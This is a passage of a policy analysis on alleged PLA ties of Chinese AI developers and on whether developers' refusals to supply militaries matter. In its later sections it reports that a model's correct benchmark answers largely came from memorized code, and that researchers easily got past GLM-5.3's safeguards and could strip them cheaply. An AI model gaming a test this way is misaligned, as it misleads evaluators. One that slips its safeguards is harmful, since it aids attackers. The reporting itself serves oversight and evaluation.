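On paper, Chinese law gives developers some room to decline military work in peacetime. American officials or journalists have linked DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu to the PLA. DeepSeek did not respond. The other three rejected the accusations, but denying ties to the army does not commit them to refusing military work.

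| Company | What documents show | What others allege | What the company says |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | PLA units asked for its models | It gave the military direct help | No reply to questions about military use |
| Alibaba | PLA units asked for Qwen | It gave the PLA customer data, AI services and software flaws | The allegations are "completely false" |
| Baidu | A PLA university team wrote about using its chatbot | The team connected the chatbot to a military system | It had no partnership with the university |
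| Zhipu | A PLA unit asked for its GLM models | People tied to a PLA cyber unit visited its offices | It rejected its 2025 blacklisting |

### DeepSeek

The most serious claim about DeepSeek is that its support for the military went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models. The claim comes from the unnamed State Department official who cited procurement records to Reuters in June 2025. In the story, which the Taipei Times carried, the official also said DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, and accused it of sharing users' information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The story does not name any institution or describe any particular service.

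The official's phrase "technology services" could mean that a PLA institute opened an ordinary paid account and sent its questions to DeepSeek's servers, which would show only that DeepSeek does not screen its customers. It could also mean that DeepSeek sent engineers to adapt a model for the institute. Of these two, only the second would be deliberate help and justify the claim that DeepSeek had helped "willingly".

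In October 2025 a State Department spokesman repeated the claim on the record in almost the same words, leaving out the official's opening "we understand that". A public statement carries more weight than an anonymous one because the department has to answer for it, but the spokesman gave Reuters no new evidence. DeepSeek did not reply when Reuters asked about military uses of its AI, according to TechCentral. The questions it left unanswered in the June story were about its privacy practices and how it obtained Nvidia chips.

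In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the US commerce secretary that DeepSeek was "now integrated" into PLA systems. The committee's summary of the letter, *Moolenaar* (2026), relies on documents about the extensive technical support Nvidia gave DeepSeek. Those documents may help explain how DeepSeek built such good models, but they are poor evidence of what DeepSeek did for the PLA, which could have downloaded the finished models like anyone else.

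DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting that Xi Jinping held with private entrepreneurs in Beijing in February 2025, a few weeks after the release of R1. The guests also included Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and the chairman of New Hope, a company best known for animal feed, so the invitation is weak evidence for the view, held by some, that DeepSeek serves the state. It does show that Liang had official favour, and therefore something to lose by refusing a request, but not that anyone made one.

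### Alibaba

In mid-November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused Alibaba of supporting Chinese military "operations" against American targets. According to Reuters' *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*, the memo drew on declassified top-secret intelligence, and the newspaper did not say what the operations were.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* lists the customer data that Alibaba allegedly gave to the Chinese authorities and the PLA, including IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records. Firstpost's *Alibaba enabled Chinese military cyber activity, provided data access, US memo alleges* (2025) adds allegations that Alibaba provided the PLA with AI-related services and that some employees passed on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's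 makers do not yet know about.

Of the allegations, only the one about AI services might involve Qwen, and it is the vaguest. It could refer to Alibaba's engineers building a military model or to a PLA unit renting Alibaba's servers. The allegation about customer data is clearer, but it is weaker evidence of what Alibaba wants, because Chinese law lets police and state security agencies demand data.

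The Financial Times could not verify the allegations, as both Hürriyet Daily News and Alibaba's reply noted. Firstpost appears to have misread this when it writes that American officials could not verify every element, which would be a more damaging admission. The White House declined to comment.

Alibaba called the report "completely false" and blamed "a rogue voice" who wanted to undermine President Trump's recent trade deal with China. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing would never require companies to hand over data held abroad in violation of local laws. That statement doesn't cover data held in China or address AI services. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, wondered whether Washington was looking for a reason to act against providers of open-weight models such as Alibaba. The timing makes the question reasonable, but the allegation could still be true.

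Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, accepted the allegations at once. In a press statement (*Moolenaar*, 2025), he said Alibaba "has no choice" but to give the Party sensitive data and details of software flaws, or it would suffer as Jack Ma had. Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ma's financial company, Ant Group, in November 2020, shortly after he criticised them in a speech. This is good evidence that Beijing punishes executives who defy it, though the army was not involved.

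The State Department says DeepSeek helps the PLA willingly, while Moolenaar says Alibaba has no choice. Both could be right, since they are describing different companies. But American officials who want to know whether a Chinese developer can refuse to help the PLA should treat these as competing explanations. Cooperation reveals little about a company's attitude to the PLA if the company had no choice, and willing cooperation does not show what would happen to a company that refused.

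### Alibaba on the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. On 7 October 2025, more than a month before the White House memo became public, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress that Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD belonged on the list, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025). The Pentagon announced Alibaba's listing on 8 June 2026, when the list had 188 entries.

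The law covers companies that the Chinese military controls and companies that contribute to China's defence industry. Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, reports that the Pentagon listed Alibaba on the grounds that it is affiliated with the commission that manages China's state-owned assets and that it contributes to the defence industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

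Neither ground mentions Qwen or anything in the White House memo. The ministry administers the Seven Sons universities, but it also regulates China's internet and telecommunications companies, so a connection with it does not show that a company supplies the military. Alibaba made this point in the lawsuit it filed in California that June, writing that "a regulator is not an affiliate". It also said it had no relationship with the state-assets commission, had an independent board and held no military certification or licence.

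The lawsuit has gone fairly well for Alibaba so far. A separate law, which took effect around the end of June, bars the Pentagon from working with any company whose lobbyists also represent a blacklisted company. All of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped it as a client, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026), though a source told Reuters that Alibaba had fired them. A federal judge suspended the rule for Alibaba in July and granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 October, according to Baptista and Chen's *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (2026).

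Alibaba is still on the list. The court will decide separately whether to remove it, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). Other rulings suggest that the Pentagon's evidence can be weak. In August 2026 an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified records did not support its listing, and told a lower court to reconsider the case. The same month another court blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec. Being listed shows that the Pentagon believes a company qualifies, which is much weaker evidence than a contract with the PLA would be.

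Alibaba's denials have limits too, since they could all be true even if PLA units use Qwen every day. Its spokesperson said it was neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy, according to *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Alibaba has also said it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology, not for defence or intelligence. In October 2025, Reuters asked Alibaba about military use of Qwen, and the company did not respond.

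### Baidu

Baidu's case, the oldest of the four, began in December 2023, when Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University published an article in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*. They described giving the output of a military simulation system to commercial language models, including Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. In one example, they asked how Libyan forces would respond to an American attack.

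The story reached investors on 12 January 2024 through the South China Morning Post's *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*. The newspaper called the paper the first public confirmation by the Chinese military that it used commercial language models. This overstated the paper's authority, because a university team can publish an experiment without speaking for the armed forces. The newspaper also initially described a physical link between the military system and the chatbots, according to The Week's *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024), but a researcher can type questions into a website without such a link.

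Baidu (2024) responded the following Monday that the authors had used functions available to any member of the public, and that the paper also mentioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It described the authors as "scholars at a Chinese university" without mentioning that the university belongs to the PLA. Baidu also denied any affiliation or partnership with the university.

Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* defended the company more combatively. It argues that the paper is too vague and badly written to show that anyone ran an experiment on Ernie, and concludes that there was no link with the PLA. The argument about the experiment is plausible, since even the SCMP noted that Sun's team gave few details. But the conclusion goes too far, because researchers at a PLA university wrote about using Baidu's chatbot for a military purpose, even if they did it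 badly or only sketched how it might work.

In January 2024, Baidu offered Ernie Bot only through its own service, so unlike Meta, it could have checked its records, identified the university's accounts and closed them. Baidu did not mention any such step in its reply. Its argument that the researchers were ordinary users implies that military researchers may use the service on the same terms as everyone else.

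Baidu joined Alibaba on the Pentagon's list in June 2026 and rejected its listing as baseless.

### Zhipu

Zhipu has been under American restrictions for longer than the other three. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so American companies need a licence to sell it controlled technology. The department said Zhipu's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. An Entity List designation threatens a developer's supply of chips, while the Pentagon's list mainly restricts what the American military may buy.

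The department acted about three months after the PLA issued a notice requesting Zhipu's GLM models for use on a military office network. There is no sign that the notice prompted the decision, and Zhipu may not have known about the notice.

In a joint report in November 2026, two House committees alleged that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. IANS reports that the committees understand the bureau to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu.

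American intelligence agencies generally use "moderate confidence" for a judgement that is plausible and rests on credible sources, but is not corroborated well enough for a firmer one. If the committees follow this usage, they think a channel probably exists. They report the visits as fact and apply the phrase to their interpretation of them. They do not say what the visitors discussed, and IANS carries no reply from Zhipu.

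The bureau might have wanted something from Zhipu that was not public, such as an unreleased model or help from its engineers, since it could have obtained a published model without a visit. It had an obvious reason for interest. The House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could by itself build complete exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into computers.

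More innocently, the visitors could have come to inspect Zhipu's security, warn it about foreign hackers, hear a sales presentation that led nowhere, or ask for help that Zhipu declined to give. A one-off courtesy call is less likely because there were several visits, but they could reflect either cooperation or repeated pressure.

Weaker evidence suggests that Zhipu's founders may have had contacts in Chinese intelligence circles before the PLA's visitors arrived. *Bloomberg* (Seyfferth, 2026), an article for the German website Dr. Web, relays a Bloomberg report that four of them worked on an AI project partly funded by a Chinese institute that MI5, the British security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. However, academic projects often have several funders, and a grant to researchers does not put the company they founded at an agency's disposal.

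### Why a denial is weak evidence

A company with foreign investors or customers has good reason to deny military ties whether or not it has them. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent in Hong Kong on the Monday after the newspaper report, cutting its market value by about HK$36 billion ($4.6 billion). Investors feared American sanctions, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The shares rose as much as 4.3 percent the next day, after analysts called the fall excessive, but even then they were almost 8 percent below their price before the fall.

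Military sales would have to be very large to make up for such a loss. In one day, over a paper about a chatbot that anyone could use, Baidu lost market value worth more than eight times the combined published value of the AI-related PLA contracts in CSET's study. The drop took no cash from the company and was partly temporary, but an executive who remembered it would still be wary of confirming a connection with the PLA.

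The Pentagon's list restricts contracts with the companies on it and, from 2027, purchases of their products through third parties. Baptista and Chen report that other listed Chinese technology companies feared the 2027 rule would remove Chinese products from American defence contractors' supply chains. But Alibaba has little business in the United States, and Chelsey Tam, an analyst quoted by Morningstar, expects the greater harm to come from American investors and partners staying away. Alibaba argued in court that it depends on the trust of its American partners.

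Suppose, purely for illustration, that 99 percent of companies without military ties would deny having them when accused, and 95 percent of companies with such ties would do the same. Someone who began with even odds that a company had ties should then conclude, after hearing its denial, that the chance was 49 percent:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 0.49

The denial has changed almost nothing. Some statements deserve more weight because they are specific and lying would be risky. One is Alibaba's claim that it holds no military certification or licence, which it made to an American court and which the Pentagon's lawyers can challenge. Even if true, the claim would not rule out sales through a contractor.

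By contrast, some companies that sell mainly within China, such as Landship, advertise to the PLA. They have few foreign customers to lose, and military work makes them look trustworthy to other Chinese officials.

DeepSeek has reasons to avoid either confirming or denying military work. Confirming it would strengthen the case for American sanctions, while publicly denying it could embarrass the officials who have praised the company as a national success. DeepSeek also had no listed shares in 2025, so it did not have to reassure stock market investors as Baidu and Alibaba did. Silence may have been the least risky response, and it is not an admission of military work.

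### Refusals and foot-dragging

Chinese AI developers have made their clearest written objections to military use in their licences. DeepSeek banned it until R1, and MiniMax still bans it for M2.7. But a licence sets a general rule, which the company may never apply to the PLA. This differs from an open refusal, in which a company or its staff turn down a specific request from the Chinese military and say so publicly.

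In October 2022 the Chinese robotics company Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in publicly pledging not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The companies did not pledge to refuse military customers, and they exempted existing technologies that governments use for defence. The Chinese military has since used armed Unitree robot dogs in drills, according to state media images described by Reuters. Unitree did not respond to questions about its PLA work. It may have kept its promise while someone else bought the robots and fitted the guns, in which case the pledge, like a licence, failed to control what others did with the product. Unitree is now on the Pentagon's list as well.

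Refusals by individual employees would be harder for outsiders to detect. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Chinese employees who organised a similar letter against the PLA would risk much more than their jobs. An engineer who objected would be safer claiming a heavy workload, asking for a transfer or leaving, and newspapers would not report any of these as a refusal.

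Chinese technology companies have resisted other parts of the state. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba's and Tencent's financial businesses had refused to give customers' loan data to Baihang, a credit bureau backed by the central bank. The data helped them decide whom to lend to, and sharing it would have helped their rivals. But in September 2021, after the government had stopped the share sale of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and ordered it to restructure, Ant's consumer-loan service said it had begun sharing credit data with the central bank.

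This is useful evidence that not every Chinese company obeys every official at once, but much weaker evidence that a company could refuse the army. The companies were bargaining with a financial regulator over a commercial asset and could argue about customers' consent or the terms of exchange, yet they eventually gave way. Refusing the PLA would be more sensitive because it would involve national security, where officials have less patience and can more easily present an objection as disloyalty.

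Another case suggests that a small lapse can be enough to annoy the authorities. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. The engineer had followed normal practice among security researchers and was probably not defying anyone. A company penalized this way for a slow report would have reason to expect a worse penalty for an open refusal.

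### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An American developer, Anthropic, openly refused its own military in 2026. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, an extraordinary step against an American company that was willing to do most of the military work the Pentagon wanted.

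In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

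The American government therefore punished a developer for setting conditions, and courts have left part of the punishment in place. Unlike a Chinese developer, Anthropic could object in public, keep operating, sue the government and persuade at least one court that the government had broken the law. Alibaba has also used American courts against the Pentagon, but it has no comparable way to resist the PLA in China, where the Party controls the judges.

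We cannot infer from the comparison what Chinese developers would do if they had courts like those in the United States. Some might welcome military contracts, as several American AI companies have. Anthropic also did not refuse all military work, so its case is a poor guide to what would happen to an American company that did.

Anthropic also had more to withhold because Claude is a closed model. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A PLA unit that runs R1 or Qwen on its own network does not face that risk from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the developer may never have to decide whether to agree to military use.

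## Whether a foreign developer's refusal still matters once domestic models exist

When an American developer turns away a PLA unit that has R1 or Qwen on its own servers, the unit loses whatever the developer's model could do better than the best model it can still get, for as long as that gap lasts. It also loses the time and money it spends on any switch between models.

### A test with invented numbers

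Suppose a military wants a model to plan supply routes, and only models that score at least 70 on some test are reliable enough. A foreign developer refuses to supply one that scores 80. The best domestic model scores 60, and eight months later a new one scores 75. The refusal leaves the military without a reliable model for those eight months. After that it no longer affects this task, although the refused model still scores 5 points higher.

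The refusal makes no difference if the task needs a score of only 50, as summarising news reports might, because the domestic model is good enough from the start. Even the newer domestic model falls short on a task that needs 78, and the disadvantage caused by the refusal keeps growing.

| Score the task needs | Domestic model at first (60) | Domestic model after eight months (75) | What refusal costs |
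|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Good enough | Good enough | Nothing |
| 70 | Too weak | Good enough | Eight months |
| 78 | Too weak | Too weak | Eight months and counting |

The military may lose less time than the table suggests. If it needs six months to collect data, buy servers and train staff whichever model it uses, it could not have started with the refused model before month six. It starts with the domestic one in month eight, so the refusal delays it by two months.

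A fixed threshold also suits some tasks better than others. A military hospital needs accurate records, whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. In cyber operations, the opponent may be using the refused model, so those last 5 points could still matter after the domestic model has passed 70.

Switching models takes little work for most of the projects in the public record. A laboratory that moves from Llama to Qwen can reuse its training data, and with LoRA it retrains only a small fraction of the weights, though it has to repeat its tests. If it has already downloaded Llama, a refusal doesn't force it to switch.

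### Applying the test to the four forms of refusal

A licence ban fails this test even without domestic models. Meta's ban was already ineffective against the PLA. ChatBIT's developers used LLaMA-13B despite Meta's terms, so the ban made no difference to the best model they could get.

Blocking access to a closed model mainly deprives the PLA of the best models for unclassified work, such as translating foreign news or writing ordinary software. The PLA would probably not have sent sensitive work to OpenAI's servers even with permission, because military researchers want to keep it on isolated networks. Disguised accounts and distillation reduce the loss. Unit 96941, for example, wanted one skill from GPT-3.5, and the published summaries were enough to teach that skill to another model.

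Withholding a model's weights hinders a military more than other forms of refusal, because the military needs the weights to run the model on a closed network. The effect lasts until someone publishes the weights of an equally good model. The publisher may even be the company that withheld the original weights, as with Meta's Muse Spark.

An American company's refusal to send engineers barely affects the PLA, since integrators such as 100 Trust already do the engineering work. The same refusal from DeepSeek or Zhipu would matter more, because an outside integrator is unlikely to know a model as well as the people who trained it.

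### How far behind the Chinese models are

The size of the loss therefore depends mainly on the gap between the best closed American models and the best Chinese models that anyone can download. In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which found that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of six months.

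The gap for the PLA could be smaller than public models suggest. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, considers it quite possible that China has much better models in private. Those would help the PLA only if their developers shared them.

The American developer Anthropic raised the alarm about Zhipu's cyber abilities in September. Its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits by itself, like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. In a House Homeland Security Committee report, the chairmen concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. But the gap in their own example is five months, only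 one month shorter than the lead they say has been lost.

Zhipu's figures, which Baptista and Chen reported in August, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming software flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
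| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

On these figures, the gap had closed for finding flaws but was still wide for exploiting them. Four extra hours let GLM-5.3 complete another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 another 66, and Mythos 5 completed more in two hours than GLM-5.3 did in six.

A high score for finding flaws may also exaggerate what a military would gain. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized during training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Closed models also use memorized code. Memorized code would help less against an opponent's private software, which was probably not in the training data.

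Other measurements suggest a lag of about half a year in cyber work as a whole. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that figure on an index from the research group Epoch AI, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the previous GLM model four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The September finding is good evidence that the gap is narrow, and it may have nearly disappeared in finding flaws. But a military that needs working attacks still loses something when it can't use the best American model.

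### The argument that refusal no longer matters

For most of the military work in the public record, though, half a year makes little difference. Picking weapons out of news reports, for example, required only a small model and the researchers' own data. A good model from 2025 is probably also enough for translation, medical records and document drafting.

Substitutes are plentiful too. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 700 million downloads by April 2026, according to CNAS's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). GLM-5.3 has an MIT licence and 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At that size, it needs less than half as much memory as DeepSeek's R1.

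Nobody can recall model weights that have already been downloaded. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the PLA could still use R1, Qwen and GLM-5.3 for as long as it had machines to run them. A foreign developer's refusal can therefore affect only what the PLA gains beyond what these models can already do, and that baseline rises with each new open release.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made a broader version of this argument. McFaul and Bresnick quote him as saying that the PLA can't rely on American chips for security reasons and that China doesn't need American technology to build its military. Huang wants to sell chips to China, and McFaul and Bresnick counter his claim by citing PLA requests for Nvidia hardware. The argument is stronger for models than for chips, since a model costs nothing to copy and China can produce good models of its own.

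Stamos worries that restrictions can hurt the country that imposes them. In June 2026 he told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for "cutting each other off left and right". Any refusal that also blocks friendly users, as Meta's original ban did, is open to this criticism.

Refusal would also matter less if Ryan Fedasiuk is right. In a Washington Post story carried by The Nightly, he says that if Chinese models keep improving, the race will be about deploying the best AI, not building it. A military that takes a year to put any model into service gets little from a six-month lead. The short deadlines in CSET's collection suggest that some units may be able to adopt a new model before the next one makes it obsolete, though they may not manage it in practice.

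### What a few months can be worth

The test so far treats a delay only as lost time for one side. The other side can use that time, so a refusal can still have an effect after the substitute arrives. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If the software's makers fixed a flaw in May, an attacker who obtained a similar model in August could not exploit that flaw on updated machines.

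This is the best argument for withholding a model, even if only for a few months. It depends on defenders fixing what they find, and many organisations are slow to install updates. It also applies mainly to work where one side can remove the other's opportunities. Keeping a good translation model from the PLA for a few months, for example, would give nobody a lasting advantage.

Zhipu argues that open release also helps defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them in the two most serious classes. Zhipu gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Zhipu and Anthropic disagree partly about whether defenders do better when a few of them get a long head start or when everyone, including attackers, gets early access.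 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned publicly about open models with hacking skills. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, so they would benefit commercially if governments agreed with them.

Building refusals into an open model is unlikely to preserve the delay. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. The House chairmen say removing the safeguards altogether takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

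RSIS is more hopeful about technical safeguards such as Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting harmful outputs. But Llama Guard is a separate model, and an army can leave it out. The commentary also proposes early warning of suspicious military use and voluntary transparency about state projects. These measures might help other governments prepare, but they would not stop anyone from getting a model.

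GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. If those scenarios resemble what a military cyber unit needs, a model at this level is useful for some operations but still too weak for most. Refusing such a unit a stronger closed model would hinder it, possibly a great deal during a crisis, when it can't wait for the next Chinese release.

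### Substitutes that depend on American models

McFaul and Bresnick make a different case for denial, based on where China's substitutes come from. To their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models and have trained many of them on American-designed chips. Slowing these laboratories should therefore slow the PLA too. This argument supports export controls on chips more than refusals by model developers, but it also applies to a developer that stops Chinese laboratories from training on its outputs.

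Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considers those outputs more important. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) argues that Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones because Chinese developers distil the American models. Mahmood thinks independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag. If that is right, blocking access to American models matters a great deal, because it would also weaken the Chinese models that are supposed to make such a block irrelevant.

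But Epoch AI, whose data Mahmood uses, found that the lag ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and the start of 2026, with an average of seven. Published research and staff who change jobs could also keep a follower fairly close behind. Mahmood acknowledges that it's hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

GLM-5.3 is some evidence that the dependence on American models has limits. Because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Zhipu probably had few of its answers to train on, yet within five months GLM-5.3 came close enough to it at building exploits to alarm Anthropic. Zhipu could have learned from other American models in the meantime, but a laboratory that relied entirely on copying the leader should have struggled most to match the model it could not access.

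A foreign developer that tries to cut off China's AI laboratories has to treat much of the country's civilian AI industry as a route to the PLA. This could slow military work more than any ban on the PLA alone, but it would also affect far more people with no connection to that work, because the laboratories have millions of ordinary customers.

### Complicity and precedent

A developer may also refuse because it doesn't want to take part in the PLA's research, and that reason remains even if the PLA can use a domestic model instead. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague can get George a job researching them, and if he declines, it will go to someone who will do the work more eagerly. Williams used the case to argue that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, which a simple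 comparison of outcomes leaves out.

An American developer facing a request from the PLA is in much the same position. Refusing might save nobody, because DeepSeek's engineers could do the work instead, but that doesn't make accepting innocent. If the American developer's engineers adapted a model for targeting and it helped to kill people, they would have contributed to those deaths.

A company's complicity depends on what it knew and did. Meta published Llama for everyone and objected when it learned of ChatBIT, so it contributed to that project without intending to. A company that knowingly kept a PLA institute's account open would be more involved, and one that sent engineers more involved still. On this view, refusing to send engineers can matter most to the developer, because sending them would be the clearest form of participation, even though the PLA could easily replace them.

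Governments have good reason not to give complicity much weight in public policy, because a company can avoid it without weakening the PLA. A company could even spend effort on a prominent ban that changes nothing and neglect security measures that would make a difference. Complicity can still matter to the company, but a defence ministry needs to know whether a rule will weaken the PLA.

Precedent is a more practical reason to refuse. A developer that supplied the PLA because Chinese substitutes exist would find it harder to refuse other armed forces that could make the same claim. It would also have to judge each time whether the substitute was as good, when the customer and its own sales staff both wanted the answer to be yes. A general rule against such work avoids both problems, although some refusals under it will achieve nothing.

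A precedent can also influence other companies, but there is little evidence for this. RSIS cites BLOOM, an open model released with restrictions on its use, as an example of what developers can do together. The military bans in DeepSeek's old licence and MiniMax's current one show that the idea reached China. But DeepSeek has dropped its ban and Meta has made exceptions to its own, so the next developer is under little pressure to refuse.

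### Whether refusal speeds up domestic substitution

Some critics of technology controls argue that refusal backfires because it drives the excluded country to build its own version sooner. The mechanism is clear for chips, since a Chinese buyer who can't get Nvidia's may pay Huawei instead, and Huawei can spend the money on making better ones.

Most of that mechanism is missing when the models are free. A laboratory that used Llama paid Meta nothing, and it usually paid Alibaba nothing if it switched to Qwen. The switch might bring Alibaba some useful feedback or prestige, though a PLA unit on a closed network is unlikely to send bug reports. Meta's ban therefore gave Chinese developers very little extra money to help them catch up.

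The timing also suggests that Meta's ban was not the reason Chinese models displaced Llama. Suppliers such as DataExa and TRS had turned to Chinese models before Meta publicly objected to the PLA's use of Llama, and Meta never enforced the ban. It could still have worried a cautious buyer, but these suppliers had more ordinary reasons to switch.

The ban also cannot explain why civilian users, whom it did not affect, made the same move to Chinese models. Chinese models' share of AI workloads worldwide rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to CNAS. Civilian users must account for most of that growth.

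A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Many PLA purchasing documents require domestic technology, which McFaul and Bresnick attribute to Beijing's continued push for self-sufficiency. American restrictions on chips and software have given that policy an obvious justification, and officials who fear further restrictions may prefer a Chinese model even when nobody has refused them a foreign one. But China wanted its own technology long before Llama existed, so it's difficult to say how much any one refusal added.

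OpenAI's block on Chinese users is more likely than Meta's ban to have helped finance Chinese developers. In July 2024 OpenAI began to block Chinese users of its API, and Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered them free usage to attract them. Unlike Llama's users, these were paying customers, and some of their money presumably went to Chinese developers. But OpenAI refused the whole country, where most of its users were civilians. A developer that could reliably refuse only the military would do much less to finance its competitors.

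Refusal can still delay a military even if it speeds up substitution. In the invented example, suppose the refusal spurs domestic developers to produce the model that scores 75 after five months instead of eight. The military still waits five months, when it could have had the foreign model at once. But the refusing side will face a stronger domestic industry the next time it refuses. It also gives up the chance to make the military dependent on a hosted service that it could cut off in a crisis, although a careful military would avoid relying on one.
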